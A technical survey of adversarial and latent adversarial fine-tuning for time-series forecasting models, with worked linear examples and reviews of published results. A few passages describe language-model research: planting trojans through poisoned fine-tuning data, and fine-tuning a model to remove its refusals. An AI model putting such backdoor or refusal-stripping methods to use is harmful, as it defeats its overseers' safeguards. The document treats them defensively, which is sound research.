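$$(|e|+\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)^2=e^2+2\epsilon|e|\,\lVert w\rVert_1+\epsilon^2\lVert w\rVert_1^2.$$

Lasso, a common form of regression, minimises $e^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$, which keeps weights small and sets many to exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues compared it with adversarial training on data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables each, and found nearly identical weights across a wide range of settings. In a forecaster, a weight of exactly zero means that the model ignores a reading, so an attacker gains nothing by changing it. Unlike Lasso's penalty, adversarial training's penalty on the weights grows with $|e|$, so it penalises sensitivity more on series that the model forecasts badly.

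Ribeiro and colleagues also studied models with more parameters than training examples, which can fit their training data exactly in many ways. When the perturbation budget is below a certain threshold, adversarial training still finds an exact fit, the one with the smallest norm. They caution that in practice adversarially trained models still make large errors on new perturbed inputs, often much larger than their errors on perturbed training inputs.

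### Where the linear case stops being a guide

A linear model has the same weights everywhere, so its sensitivity is the same for every context. If training on electricity data reduces $\lVert w\rVert_1$, the model is also less sensitive on sales data, although it may forecast them worse. The sensitivity of a neural network varies with the input. For a small budget, the worst perturbation moves one forecast value by roughly

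$$\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x f_\theta(x)\rVert_1,$$

and the gradient can be small near the training contexts and large elsewhere.

A simple nonlinear rule shows the difficulty. Suppose a model extrapolates if the last two readings differ by more than 0.5 and uses persistence otherwise. It extrapolates on the climbing series in the table and uses persistence on the hovering one, where extrapolation would have a larger error. With $\epsilon=0.1$, its attacked errors on the two series are 0.3 and 0.2. Given the context 5.00 and 5.45, a difference of 0.45, the model forecasts 5.45. An attacker who changes the readings to 4.90 and 5.55 raises the difference to 0.65, and the forecast jumps to 6.20. This shift of 0.75 is two and a half times the largest that the same attacker could cause against plain extrapolation. Fine-tuning on series like the two in the table would not correct this, because none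 of their contexts have differences near the 0.5 threshold.

The nonlinear case also makes the search harder. For the context 5.00 and 5.35, changing either reading alone by 0.1 leaves the model on persistence, but changing both takes it past the switch and moves the forecast by 0.65. The gradient for the older reading is zero at the unaltered context, so a search that starts there never changes that reading and moves the forecast by only 0.1. Starting from a random point can avoid this problem, but not always.

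*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) suggests only that its linear results "may also be relevant in many nonlinear cases". These results are most useful for understanding what the objective rewards, and can't be used to predict how a large transformer will behave on contexts it has not trained on.

### Choosing the target

Someone who fine-tunes a model on historical data knows the true future, unlike a live attacker, and can use it both to find perturbations and to compute the loss. *IdealTSF* (Wang, Lu and Zhang, 2025), a framework for forecasting from noisy and incomplete data, does this in its adversarial training step. Training against the true future adapts the model to the new domain while making it less sensitive to perturbations, as the toy round showed. A fair test of the method therefore needs a second model trained on the same data without attacks.

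The alternative is to train the model so that its forecast from the perturbed context stays close to the clean forecast. *LORE* (2025) takes a similar approach with image models, adversarially fine-tuning encoders without labels while constraining their outputs to stay close to the clean ones. Not needing labels is less of an advantage in forecasting, because every historical series already contains the values to predict.

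If the clean forecast comes from a frozen copy of the original model, fine-tuning preserves that model's behaviour, including its mistakes. A frozen copy of the extrapolation rule would keep pulling the forecast for the hovering series towards 4.8, although the next reading was 5.1. Using the model being trained to produce the clean forecast is worse, because a model that makes the same forecast for every context is stable but useless. In the linear case, the loss is then just $(\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)^2$, which is smallest when every weight is zero. This version therefore needs an additional loss on the true future or another anchor.

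The choice of loss also depends on whether the model forecasts quantiles. The usual loss for a 0.9 quantile is nine times as large when the outcome lies above the forecast as when it lies equally far below, so the most damaging perturbation for that quantile will usually push the forecast down. But Chronos-2 forecasts all 21 of its quantiles from the same perturbed context, so the search has to find one perturbation that raises their combined loss.

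### The mix and the budget

Mądry and colleagues train on perturbed inputs alone. Another option is to weight the clean and attacked losses:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),y).$$

In the linear case with squared loss, this gives $e^2+2\lambda\epsilon|e|\,\lVert w\rVert_1+\lambda\epsilon^2\lVert w\rVert_1^2$. Halving $\lambda$ therefore halves the whole penalty on sensitivity, while halving $\epsilon$ halves the middle term and quarters the last. Lowering $\lambda$ keeps strong attacks in training but gives them less weight, whereas lowering $\epsilon$ removes them.

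A budget that is too large destroys the forecast. Ribeiro and colleagues show that all weights become zero once

$$\epsilon\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert X^{\top}y\rVert_\infty}{\lVert y\rVert_1},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training contexts and $y$ here collects their outcomes. For standardised data with a roughly normal distribution, the right-hand side is about the strongest correlation between any one reading in the context and the outcome, divided by 0.8. If that correlation is 0.7, the threshold is about 0.88 standard deviations. The largest budget in the attacks by Zhang and colleagues exceeds this on a series with variance 1. A linear forecaster that trained against this budget on such a series would ignore the context and always predict the mean. A neural network has more ways to respond, but it faces the same problem that the attacker can erase most of the information in the context.

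The position of the readings changed by the training attacks also matters. If the attacks always change the last quarter of the context, the linear penalty applies only to the weights on those readings. The model can then lower its loss by relying more on older readings, but it has never trained against attacks that change them. Varying the positions and the share $r$ during fine-tuning would reduce this risk.

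The budget should also reflect what a real attacker can do. Su and colleagues trace the earliest attacks on forecasters to methods for images, which treat a time series as a one-dimensional picture. Training with such attacks perturbs every window separately, so it prepares the model for changes that a single tampered sensor couldn't produce. In the linear formula, including these unrealistic perturbations can make the penalty on sensitivity larger than necessary. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* narrows the set differently, by adding a detector as a constraint during adversarial training. This makes sense if the operator would notice and discard some of the perturbed inputs.

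### The search and its starting point

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the fastest search because it takes a single step. It computes one gradient and moves every reading by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. PGD takes several smaller steps, each with its own gradient, so using fewer steps makes each training update faster. In the image experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss stopped rising after a small number of PGD steps, so training may need far fewer than the 300 iterations that Zhang and colleagues used for their attacks.

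The number and size of the steps have to fit the budget. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and a step size of 0.05, moving a reading from its true value to the limit takes ten steps, and moving it from one limit to the other takes twenty. If a developer cuts the search to five steps without making each step larger, the model trains against a much smaller budget than the nominal one.

An unlucky start can make the search fail even for a linear model. In the earlier toy model, suppose the true next reading is 12.6, which gives a clean error of 0.5, and the random start is +0.4 on the third reading and −0.4 on the fourth. This start lowers the forecast from 13.1 to 12.5, slightly below the true value. Lowering the forecast further now increases the error, so PGD follows the gradient down to 12.35. The final error is 0.25, half the error without any attack, while the true worst case is 1.25. Running PGD from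 several starting points and keeping the most damaging result avoids this but takes more computation.

All of these searches need a gradient that reaches the context, so a developer could apply the standard algorithm to Chronos-2 as is, but the original Chronos would require changes.

### All parameters or a small adapter

Step 4 can update every parameter or only a few. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) compares full fine-tuning of pretrained forecasting models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the best-known method for training a small adapter. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the layer uses $W+BA$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 16,000 trainable values instead of a million.

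An adapter is easy to remove, so an operator can keep the original model and switch between the two versions. It also limits how far fine-tuning can move the model from what it learned in pretraining, which may prevent fine-tuning from removing a weakness spread across many layers. Linear probing is the extreme case because it trains only a final linear layer. It can change how much the output relies on each internal feature, but a perturbation will distort those features as much as before.

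There is little evidence on which option gives better protection. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine Tuning* (2025), a study of computer vision models, notes that even the effect of ordinary fine-tuning on robustness is largely unexplored. An adapter reduces the memory needed for the update, but the search in step 2 still has to compute gradients through the whole network back to the context.

### Methods that are easy to confuse with it

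**Noise augmentation** perturbs training inputs at random. For a linear model, adding $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ to each reading with independent random signs gives an expected squared error of $e^2+\epsilon^2\sum_i w_i^2$. On the hovering series with $\epsilon=0.1$, extrapolation has an expected squared error of 0.14 with noise and 0.36 under attack. The gap widens with longer contexts because the random changes mostly cancel. Noise augmentation therefore barely penalizes sensitivity spread thinly over many readings, although an attacker can exploit all of them at once.

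Wang and colleagues first train part of their model on data with sudden jumps, noise at several time scales and missing stretches. They later perturb both the inputs and the model's weights, to favour solutions where small weight changes have little effect. Their main goal is accuracy on imperfect data, and their short-term forecasting tests add random noise of 5% to 35%, so good results are only weak evidence that the model would resist an attacker. *SIFT* (2026) fine-tunes pretrained forecasting models to make similar predictions on original and perturbed inputs, so that they don't overfit to spurious patterns in the new data. This resembles adversarial fine-tuning with the clean forecast as the target, but it protects against an attacker only to the extent that its perturbations resemble the attacker's.

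**Ordinary fine-tuning** keeps the outer minimisation but omits the inner attack. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), a review of pretrained forecasters, describes it as a way to specialise a pretrained model for a particular task. Fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's sensitivity. If extrapolation reduces error on the new data, a model that fits the data better will also be easier to attack.

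Generative adversarial networks train two networks against each other. A generator produces artificial data, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real data. Adversarial fine-tuning replaces the second network with a search procedure that has no trainable parameters and starts afresh on every batch. A forecaster trained against a discriminator learns to produce realistic-looking forecasts, but these can still change sharply when someone alters the context.

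**Adversarial selection of synthetic datasets** comes from models for ordinary data tables. These models can be pretrained entirely on synthetic datasets. In *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025) adjust the dataset generator during training so that it produces more of the kinds of dataset on which the model performs badly. They measure difficulty by the optimality gap, the difference between the model's performance and the best achievable performance, which they estimate with strong conventional methods such as XGBoost and random forests. Raw error would be a poor measure because an adversary could maximise it by generating random labels that no method can predict.

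This is also a min-max problem, but the adversary chooses whole datasets instead of altering the inputs of a given one. "Robust" here means the model performs well on many kinds of data. Peroni and colleagues used fewer than 100,000 additional datasets to improve the TabPFN V2 classifier's average score on standard benchmarks by up to 6%. *RAD-TFM* (2026) extends the method by matching the artificial data to real datasets from a chosen domain, and reports gains of up to 10.8 percentage points over the strongest baseline. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes a similar system called APT, in which the data generators keep changing throughout pretraining. The two lines of work are easy to confuse because TabPFN-TS, one of the six forecasters that Zhang and colleagues attacked, is adapted from TabPFN. The benchmark scores here measure accuracy on unaltered data, not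 resistance to attacks.

In research on language models, "adversarial fine-tuning" sometimes refers instead to an attack in which someone fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals of harmful requests.

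## Fine-tuning against perturbations of internal activations

Latent adversarial training attacks the model during training by perturbing its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, while leaving the context unchanged. Researchers developed it for image and language models. It could be useful for forecasting because electricity and sales data look different but may produce similar activations, so protection learned at that level might carry over from one to the other.

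### The objective

A developer first chooses a layer, which splits the network into two parts. The lower part $h$, with parameters $\theta_1$, turns the context into activations. The upper part $u$, with parameters $\theta_2$, turns the activations into a forecast. In this notation, the objective that Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give is

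$$\min_{\theta_1,\theta_2}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(u_{\theta_2}(h_{\theta_1}(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The perturbation $\delta$ now has one entry for each activation instead of one for each reading. A training round has the same steps, except that PGD searches over this $\delta$ and the upper layers compute the forecast from the perturbed activations. The activations $h_{\theta_1}(x)$ don't change during the search, so PGD only needs to backpropagate through the upper layers.

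Casper and colleagues use perturbations of a model's activations as a stand-in for failures that the developer has not foreseen. Nobody perturbs the activations once the model is in use, and the paper states that it is not defending against an attacker who can access them.

A linear model shows what the objective leaves out. Let the lower part compute $Ax$ and the upper part $v\cdot Ax$. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$, the worst-case squared error is

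$$\big(|e|+\epsilon\lVert v\rVert_2\big)^2,$$

where $e$ is again the clean error. The penalty contains $v$ but not $A$. An attacker who can alter each reading by $\eta$ moves the forecast by up to $\eta\lVert A^{\top}v\rVert_1$, which depends on both. Latent training therefore puts no direct pressure on the lower layers to dampen a false reading. It also leaves a loophole. Doubling $A$ and halving $v$ gives the same forecasts and the same sensitivity to altered readings, yet it halves the penalty. A short run from pretrained parameters may not drift far in this direction, and a developer can close the loophole by scaling $\epsilon$ with the typical size of the activations.

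### What the budget means inside the network

A limit on the change in a meter reading has units, so an engineer can judge whether a tampered meter could produce a change that large, whereas a limit on the change in activations has no such meaning. For example, suppose the lower part of the earlier rule, which extrapolates from the last two readings, computes the previous reading, the latest reading and the change between them. The upper part then adds the change to the latest reading.

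An attacker who can alter each reading by 0.1 can raise the latest reading by 0.1 and the change by 0.2, which moves the forecast by 0.3. A latent budget of 0.1 per activation allows a shift of only 0.2, so it trains the model against a weaker attack than the real one. A budget of 0.2 covers everything the attacker can do to the activations, but it allows a shift of 0.4, which is more than the attacker can achieve.

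The excess comes from activations that no context can produce. For example, the change between readings of 4 and 5 is always 1, but a latent perturbation can raise the model's internal representation of the change to 1.2 without altering that of either reading. Casper and colleagues see such states as useful because they may expose failures that the developer's own input attacks miss. However, training a forecaster on them may also make it ignore real changes in order to resist attacks that cannot happen. To limit this risk, Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch.

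Normalising the budget to account for the very different spreads that activations in a layer can have made no clear difference in tests on image and language models. Those tests don't show how large the budget should be, and recent work on language models sets it by convention. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a Euclidean limit of 6.0 at four places in the network, with 16 PGD steps per search. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a limit of 2.0 and 8 steps, at roughly 20, 45, 70 and 90% of the network's depth.

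Both papers use a learning rate of 0.001 for the search. If each step moves an activation by about that much, 16 steps from zero move it by about 0.016. For a vector of 4,096 activations, this gives a perturbation of length about 1, well below the limit of 6.0. Eight steps give a length of about 0.5, well below the limit of 2.0. Unless the search starts near the limit or the gradients are large, the nominal budget would have no effect, and the number of steps would determine the strength of the training attack.

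A developer of a forecasting model could improve on a conventional choice of $\epsilon$ by running input attacks within a realistic budget, measuring how far they move the activations at the chosen layer, and setting $\epsilon$ to match. The share $r$ of altered readings is harder to translate to activations, because in models such as Moirai and UniTS, where every patch can use information from every other, changing one reading can affect the activations of all patches.

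The reversible normalisation that TimesFM, Moirai, UniTS and TimeMoE share gives the input a route to the forecast that bypasses the perturbed layer. The earlier attack that changed the readings 10, 12, 11 and 13 to 10, 12, 10.5 and 13.5 leaves the mean at 11.5 but raises the standard deviation from 1.12 to 1.37. Suppose the network is perfectly robust and returns the same standardised forecast, 1.43, for both contexts. Reversing the standardisation gives 13.10 for the first and 13.46 for the second, so the forecast still moves by 0.36. Latent training can't train the network to compensate for this, because it never alters the mean or the standard deviation.

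### Models that use discrete tokens

The bins in the original Chronos stop the gradient from reaching the context, and language models have the same problem with words. Casper and colleagues note that several earlier groups avoided it by perturbing word embeddings, the vectors that a language model looks up for its tokens. Chronos also looks up a vector for each bin. The gradient is usable at those vectors and in every later layer, so a developer could apply latent training to the original Chronos without changing the search for perturbations.

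Whether this would protect the model against false readings depends on the distances between those vectors. A real attacker can only replace one bin's vector with another's. If the latent budget is smaller than the distance between neighbouring bins, training covers no real alteration. If it is much larger, the search mostly visits points between bin vectors, which never occur in use. Pretraining determines these distances, so the number of bins a false reading crosses doesn't reliably indicate how far the vector moves. Measuring the distances before choosing $\epsilon$ would take little compute.

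### Origins in vision and language models

Casper and colleagues trace latent adversarial training to 2018, when Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The early studies aimed to protect models against ordinary small perturbations of the input. Casper and colleagues tested whether the method also protects against kinds of attack that never appeared in training, which is harder.

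They first fine-tuned each model on poisoned data to plant trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data with adversarial input perturbations, adversarial latent perturbations, or random latent perturbations of the same size. For each method, they varied the budget and used the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness as the score.

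The image experiments used ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and tested it on 18 kinds of attack excluded from training. Latent training raised the score for these attacks by 68% more than input training did. The advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5% for trojans triggered by a natural feature of the image. Most versions of the model trained on input perturbations became more vulnerable to the new attacks than before.

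The gains in text classification were far smaller. Casper and colleagues perturbed the third of 24 layers in a model that detects descriptions of injuries. This outperformed training on perturbed word embeddings by 1.1% for attacks written by people and 1.0% for trojans. In text generation, some configurations of both methods made a language model more susceptible to its trojan.

The comparison somewhat favours latent training because Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept one with good clean and robust performance, whereas input training has no layer to choose. Their rule of thumb for transformers is to perturb a relatively early layer. That may be a reasonable first guess for a forecaster, but the search would still have to pass through most of the network.

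The next step was a targeted version. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, start from the concern that fine-tuning tends to suppress a language model's unwanted abilities without removing them. Earlier latent attacks only made good answers less likely. A targeted attack steers the activations towards a particular bad answer. As *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* writes the objective, with $\tilde{y}$ for the harmful answer and $y$ for the harmless one, the quantity that the search raises and training lowers is

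$$\mathcal{L}(u(h(x)+\delta),y)-\mathcal{L}(u(h(x)+\delta),\tilde{y}).$$

This formula would fail in a forecaster that uses squared error. For a forecast $\hat{y}$, the difference $(\hat{y}-y)^2-(\hat{y}-\tilde{y})^2$ equals $2\hat{y}(\tilde{y}-y)$ plus a constant. If the attacker's target $\tilde{y}$ lies above the true value $y$, training can lower this difference indefinitely by pushing the forecast down. A developer who wants to guard against drifts should therefore use the target only in the search and compute the training loss only against the true future.

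Later work has mostly extended the method within language models. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation it needs by updating fewer parameters and simplifying the attack. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) uses latent perturbations to make models less sensitive to paraphrased prompts, after observing that the worst prompts drift in embedding space. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies the targeted version to statements from a personality questionnaire, an unusual choice of data for safety training. This approach relies on the idea that activations represent general concepts, so training on one kind of text can change behaviour on another.

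### The argument from shared features

The hope for forecasting rests on the same idea. A pretrained model may represent a daily cycle, a trend or a sudden jump in much the same way whether the series records electricity or sales. If attacks work by distorting these features, making the upper layers less sensitive to that distortion should help in every domain that uses the features.

Input perturbations also pass through these features, so it isn't obvious why latent training should depend less on the fine-tuning data. The earlier rule, which switches to extrapolation when the last two readings differ by more than 0.5, illustrates one reason. On the hovering series 5.2, 5.0, the change is −0.2. An attacker who can alter each reading by 0.1 can bring the change only to −0.4, so input training on this series never reaches the switch. A latent budget of 0.4 lets the search bring the change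 to −0.6, where the rule extrapolates and the forecast drops from 5.0 to 4.4. If the search starts from a random point beyond the switch, training works against a weakness that matters only for other series.

However, the search explores only a region around the activations that the fine-tuning data produce. If sales data produce activations far outside that region, training on electricity data may leave the model's behaviour there unchanged.

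How much domains share is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. In *Cross-device Zero-shot Label Transfer via Alignment of Time Series Foundation Model Embeddings*, Ravindra and Sehanobish (2025) passed movement data from clinical wrist devices and the Apple Watch through pretrained time-series models, then added a training method to make the two sets of embeddings match in distribution. This step would have been unnecessary if the pretrained models had already placed both devices' data in the same region. Electricity and sales data surely differ more than movement data from two devices. Still, two sets of activations can occupy different regions but vary along the same directions, and the directions may matter more for robustness.

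Transfer may also fail because training on one domain can hurt forecasts in another. In a workshop paper, *Does Cross-Domain Pre-Training Truly Help Time-Series Foundation Models?*, Zhang et al. (2025) found that pretraining on several domains improved forecasts in some and severely harmed them in others. The harm sometimes came from related domains, and unrelated ones sometimes helped. In *Bi-level Heterogeneous Learning for Time Series Foundation Models*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) argue that training on merged datasets can cause gradient conflicts, in which an update that lowers the loss on one series raises it on another. Both papers concern accuracy on unaltered data, but latent fine-tuning also uses gradient updates. Shared features alone therefore don't guarantee that an update made on electricity data will help with sales. The upper layers would also have to use those features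 in compatible ways.

There is some evidence that input attacks corrupt forecasts at an identifiable layer of the model. Achar (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models via Causal Tracing*, attacked the most sensitive quarter of a 1,024-step context in TimesFM 2.5 and identified the layer at which the perturbation became responsible for the bad forecast. A small edit to one weight matrix in that layer cut the squared error under PGD by a factor of 96 to 860. This suggests that the choice of layer could matter a great deal. The tests covered four channels of a single electricity dataset, so they don't show whether attacks on sales data act through the same layer.

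Making the upper layers less sensitive could also do harm. In *Investigating Hallucinations of Time Series Foundation Models through Signal Subspace Analysis*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied forecasts whose dynamics differ from those of the context. They linked these failures to context information that the hidden states lose across layers, and proposed amplifying the directions that carry it. Latent training may have the opposite effect, because the directions that carry the most information about the context are often those where a perturbation changes the forecast most.

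The results of Casper and colleagues offer limited support for transfer between domains, because their image tests used new attacks on the same collection of photographs rather than a new kind of data. Zhang and colleagues report substantial gains from adversarial fine-tuning with out-of-domain data, but those gains may not have come from shared features.

A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a model on electricity data, one with input perturbations and one with latent perturbations, with perturbation budgets chosen so that both are equally accurate on unaltered data. Attacking both copies' inputs on sales data would then show which is more robust. Comparing the directions in which those attacks move the activations with the perturbations found during training would show whether the proposed mechanism is at work. Nobody appears to have published this test for a forecasting model.

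## Robustness gains measured in forecasting models

Most measurements of adversarial training in forecasting come from small models trained from scratch on a single dataset. In these studies, adversarial training usually lowered the error under attack, by between a few per cent and about 95%, but in a few settings the error rose. For pretrained models, Zhang and colleagues claim substantial robustness gains even when the fine-tuning data are out-of-domain.

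### Attacks that go through other series

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses DeepVAR, a probabilistic model that forecasts several related series together, ten in this case. The attacker tries to distort the forecast of one series by altering the histories of the others, but may not alter that series' own history. For example, someone could distort the forecast for one stock by trading in others. The attack budget limits how much each value can change and the number $\kappa$ of series the attacker may alter.

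The attack has two versions. The deterministic version runs PGD on all the series, keeps the changes to the $\kappa$ series with the largest total changes, and restores the rest. The probabilistic version is a trained component that maps the context to a random perturbation. It leaves each series unchanged with some probability and alters at most $\kappa$ series on average.

Liu and colleagues defend the forecaster by training it alongside the probabilistic attacker. They update the attacker to increase the forecaster's squared error, then update the forecaster to give the true future a higher probability under the attack, and repeat. The attacker keeps its learned parameters from one context to the next, whereas PGD in the standard method starts afresh on every context. Liu and colleagues note the resemblance to generative adversarial networks.

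The table gives their results for $\kappa=9$, where the attacker may alter every series except the target. The score is a weighted quantile loss, so lower is better.

| Data and attack | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, deterministic | 0.2283 | 0.4635 | 0.1837 | 0.1970 |
| Traffic, probabilistic | 0.2283 | 0.4075 | 0.1837 | 0.1911 |
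| Electricity, deterministic | 0.2853 | 0.8282 | 0.2154 | 0.7503 |
| Electricity, probabilistic | 0.2909 | 1.0317 | 0.2342 | 0.6466 |

On traffic data, adversarial training removed nearly all of the damage from the attack. On electricity data under the deterministic attack, it lowered the attacked loss by 9%, but almost all of that gain came from better forecasts on unaltered data. The attack added 0.543 to the loss of the undefended model and 0.535 to the loss of the adversarially trained one. RED, which divides this increase by the error on unaltered data, rose from 1.9 to 2.5. Under the probabilistic attack, the kind used in training, adversarial training reduced the increase from 0.741 to 0.412.

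With smaller values of $\kappa$ the results are less regular. Under the probabilistic attack on electricity data, adversarial training lowered the loss from 0.914 to 0.527 at $\kappa=5$, but raised it from 0.725 to 0.808 at $\kappa=3$ and from 0.436 to 0.494 at $\kappa=1$. During training, the developer has to guess how many series a real attacker will alter, and a wrong guess may explain the higher losses. Chance may also play a part, since the trained model's loss on unattacked electricity data was 0.215 in one set of runs and 0.234 in the other. Differences of a few hundredths therefore mean little.

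Some attacks on traffic data improved the forecasts. At $\kappa=3$, the deterministic attack lowered the undefended model's loss from 0.228 to 0.215. The attack pulls the forecast towards a target value, so if the forecast was too low, an upward pull can bring it closer to the truth.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model on inputs with random noise. Against the deterministic attack at $\kappa=9$, its loss on the traffic data was 0.406, about twice that of the adversarially trained model. Its loss on the electricity data was 0.841, slightly worse than with no defence. These results fit the earlier argument that training on noise does little against an attacker who can make many small changes at once.

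### One-step and iterated gradient attacks

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) tested adversarial training on two LSTM networks, a recurrent design older than the transformer. One predicts a household's electricity use from about 1,400 daily averages, scaled to between 0 and 1. The other predicts the number of days until a hard disk fails, using nine years of sensor readings from the storage company Backblaze.

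The attacks on both networks were FGSM, which takes a single step, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start. On the household data, $\epsilon$ ranged from 0.05 to 0.25, so the largest budget allowed changes of up to a quarter of the full range. BIM used between 6 and 29 steps.

To defend the networks, they trained them on the original data together with copies perturbed at several values of $\epsilon$. They appear to have made the copies in advance instead of renewing them in every round, which is weaker than the min-max objective because the perturbations are not updated as the network changes.

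The table shows the root mean squared error on the scaled data. The errors under attack before training are averages over the five budgets that Krishan and colleagues tested.

| Data and attack | Before: clean | Before: attacked | After: clean | After: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, FGSM | 0.0764 | 0.2413 | 0.0761 | 0.0847 |
| Household, BIM | 0.0764 | 0.2907 | 0.0802 | 0.0949 |
| Disks, FGSM | 0.0715 | 0.2132 | 0.0206 | 0.0313 |
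| Disks, BIM | 0.0715 | 0.2487 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 |

Krishan and colleagues summarise these results as error reductions of 72.41% for electricity and 94.81% for disks. Both percentages match a comparison of the average error under attack before training with the clean error afterwards (0.2907 and 0.0802 for electricity, 0.2487 and 0.0129 for disks). If errors under attack are compared before and after training, the reduction for electricity is about 67%, while the figure for disks hardly changes.

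The household result is more convincing than the disk result because the clean error stayed about the same while the attacked error fell by two thirds. On the disk data, the clean error also fell, by 82% in the BIM case. The original disk network evidently had much room to improve, so extra training may account for much of the improvement. Krishan and colleagues did not train a comparison network for equally long on unaltered data. They also don't state whether they computed the test perturbations against the original network or the hardened one. An attack on the original would explain why BIM adds only 0.0001 to the hardened disk network's error.

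The disk data run from 0 to 255, so the disk values of $\epsilon$, 3 to 11, allow changes of only about 1 to 4% of the range, even though they are numerically much larger than the household values. Krishan and colleagues describe the disk network as inherently robust to values of $\epsilon$ up to 0.2, but a change of 0.2 is less than 0.1% of the range, so this result is little evidence of robustness.

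The second defence perturbs the gradients in each layer during training. It resembles latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations instead. On the household data, it reduced the error under attack to about 0.10, nearly as low as the first defence did. On the disk data, the error under FGSM was 0.142 to 0.146, higher than the undefended network's 0.124 at the smallest attack budget.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* reports a much smaller gain. In its tests on the Monash benchmark, a public collection of time series, adversarial training with a detector lowered Spacetime's absolute error under attack by up to 10%. The three studies use different budgets and error measures, so comparing their gains doesn't show which training method is best.

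None of them tests transfer between domains either. Krishan and colleagues call their defences transferable, but they mean that the same methods also worked when they trained a new network on the disk data. They could not have tested the hardened household network on the disk data, because the two networks have different inputs and outputs.

### The claims for pretrained models

A pretrained forecasting model accepts both electricity and sales data, so a developer can fine-tune it on one and attack it on the other. Zhang and colleagues report doing this in the second version of their study. They conclude in the abstract that simple adversarial fine-tuning is a cost-effective way to achieve "substantial robustness gains, even with out-of-domain data".

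The abstract gives no figures for these gains, and whether a gain is substantial depends heavily on the model. In the first version, PGD gave TimesFM an average RED of about 33. Fine-tuning that reduced this to 10 would be a very large gain, but the attacked error would still be eleven times the clean error. For UniTS, whose average RED was 0.5, even a perfect defence could reduce the attacked error by only about a third.

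The abstract also doesn't compare the out-of-domain gains with in-domain ones, so even a substantial gain could be a small part of what fine-tuning on data from the target domain would achieve.

### The share of the gain that transfers

A simple ratio makes such claims precise. Choose one test domain, for example sales, and one attack. Let $A_0$ be the attacked error of the original model, $A_{\text{in}}$ the attacked error after adversarial fine-tuning on sales data, and $A_{\text{out}}$ the attacked error after the same procedure on electricity data. The share of the gain that transfers is

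$$T=\frac{A_0-A_{\text{out}}}{A_0-A_{\text{in}}}.$$

For example, if the error were 2.0 for the original model, 0.8 after fine-tuning on sales and 1.1 after fine-tuning on electricity, $T$ would be 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. A value of 0 means fine-tuning on electricity gave no protection on sales, and a negative value means it made the model easier to attack. $T$ can exceed 1 if the electricity dataset is larger or more varied than the sales dataset and so provides better training.

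A forecast may still be unacceptable even when a high share of the robustness gain transfers. In the first version's results on electricity data, TimesFM had a clean error of 0.27 and an error of about 7.6 under PGD. If in-domain fine-tuning reduced the attacked error to 0.5, and 90% of this gain transferred from another domain, the out-of-domain model would have an attacked error of 1.21. That is four and a half times the clean error, compared with less than twice for the in-domain model.

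The share $T$ is unreliable for a model that is hard to attack. PGD raised the error of UniTS on electricity only from 0.28 to about 0.33. If in-domain fine-tuning recovered 0.04 of that increase, a measurement error of 0.01 in $A_{\text{out}}$ would change $T$ by 0.25.

Changes in the clean error also make the ratio harder to interpret. Adversarial fine-tuning on sales data trains a model to forecast sales as well as to resist attacks, while fine-tuning on electricity data may worsen its sales forecasts even when there is no attack. The errors on sales data below are invented.

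| Model | Clean error | Attacked error | Increase | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Fine-tuned on sales | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Fine-tuned on electricity | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.78 |

$T$, as defined above, is 0.20/0.45 = 0.44. Using the increase in error instead of the attacked error gives 0.25/0.30 = 0.83, and using RED gives 0.72/0.30 = 2.4. The RED ratio misleadingly suggests that electricity data protect sales forecasts better than sales data do, because RED divides by the clean error, which went down in one model and up in the other. The three versions agree only when all three models have the same clean error.

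The errors under attack are more useful to an operator who expects attacks, because the business would act on the attacked forecasts. The increase in error is more useful to someone who wants to know whether robustness carries over. Since RED is the main robustness score in the first version of the study, it matters which quantity Zhang and colleagues meant when they called the gains substantial.

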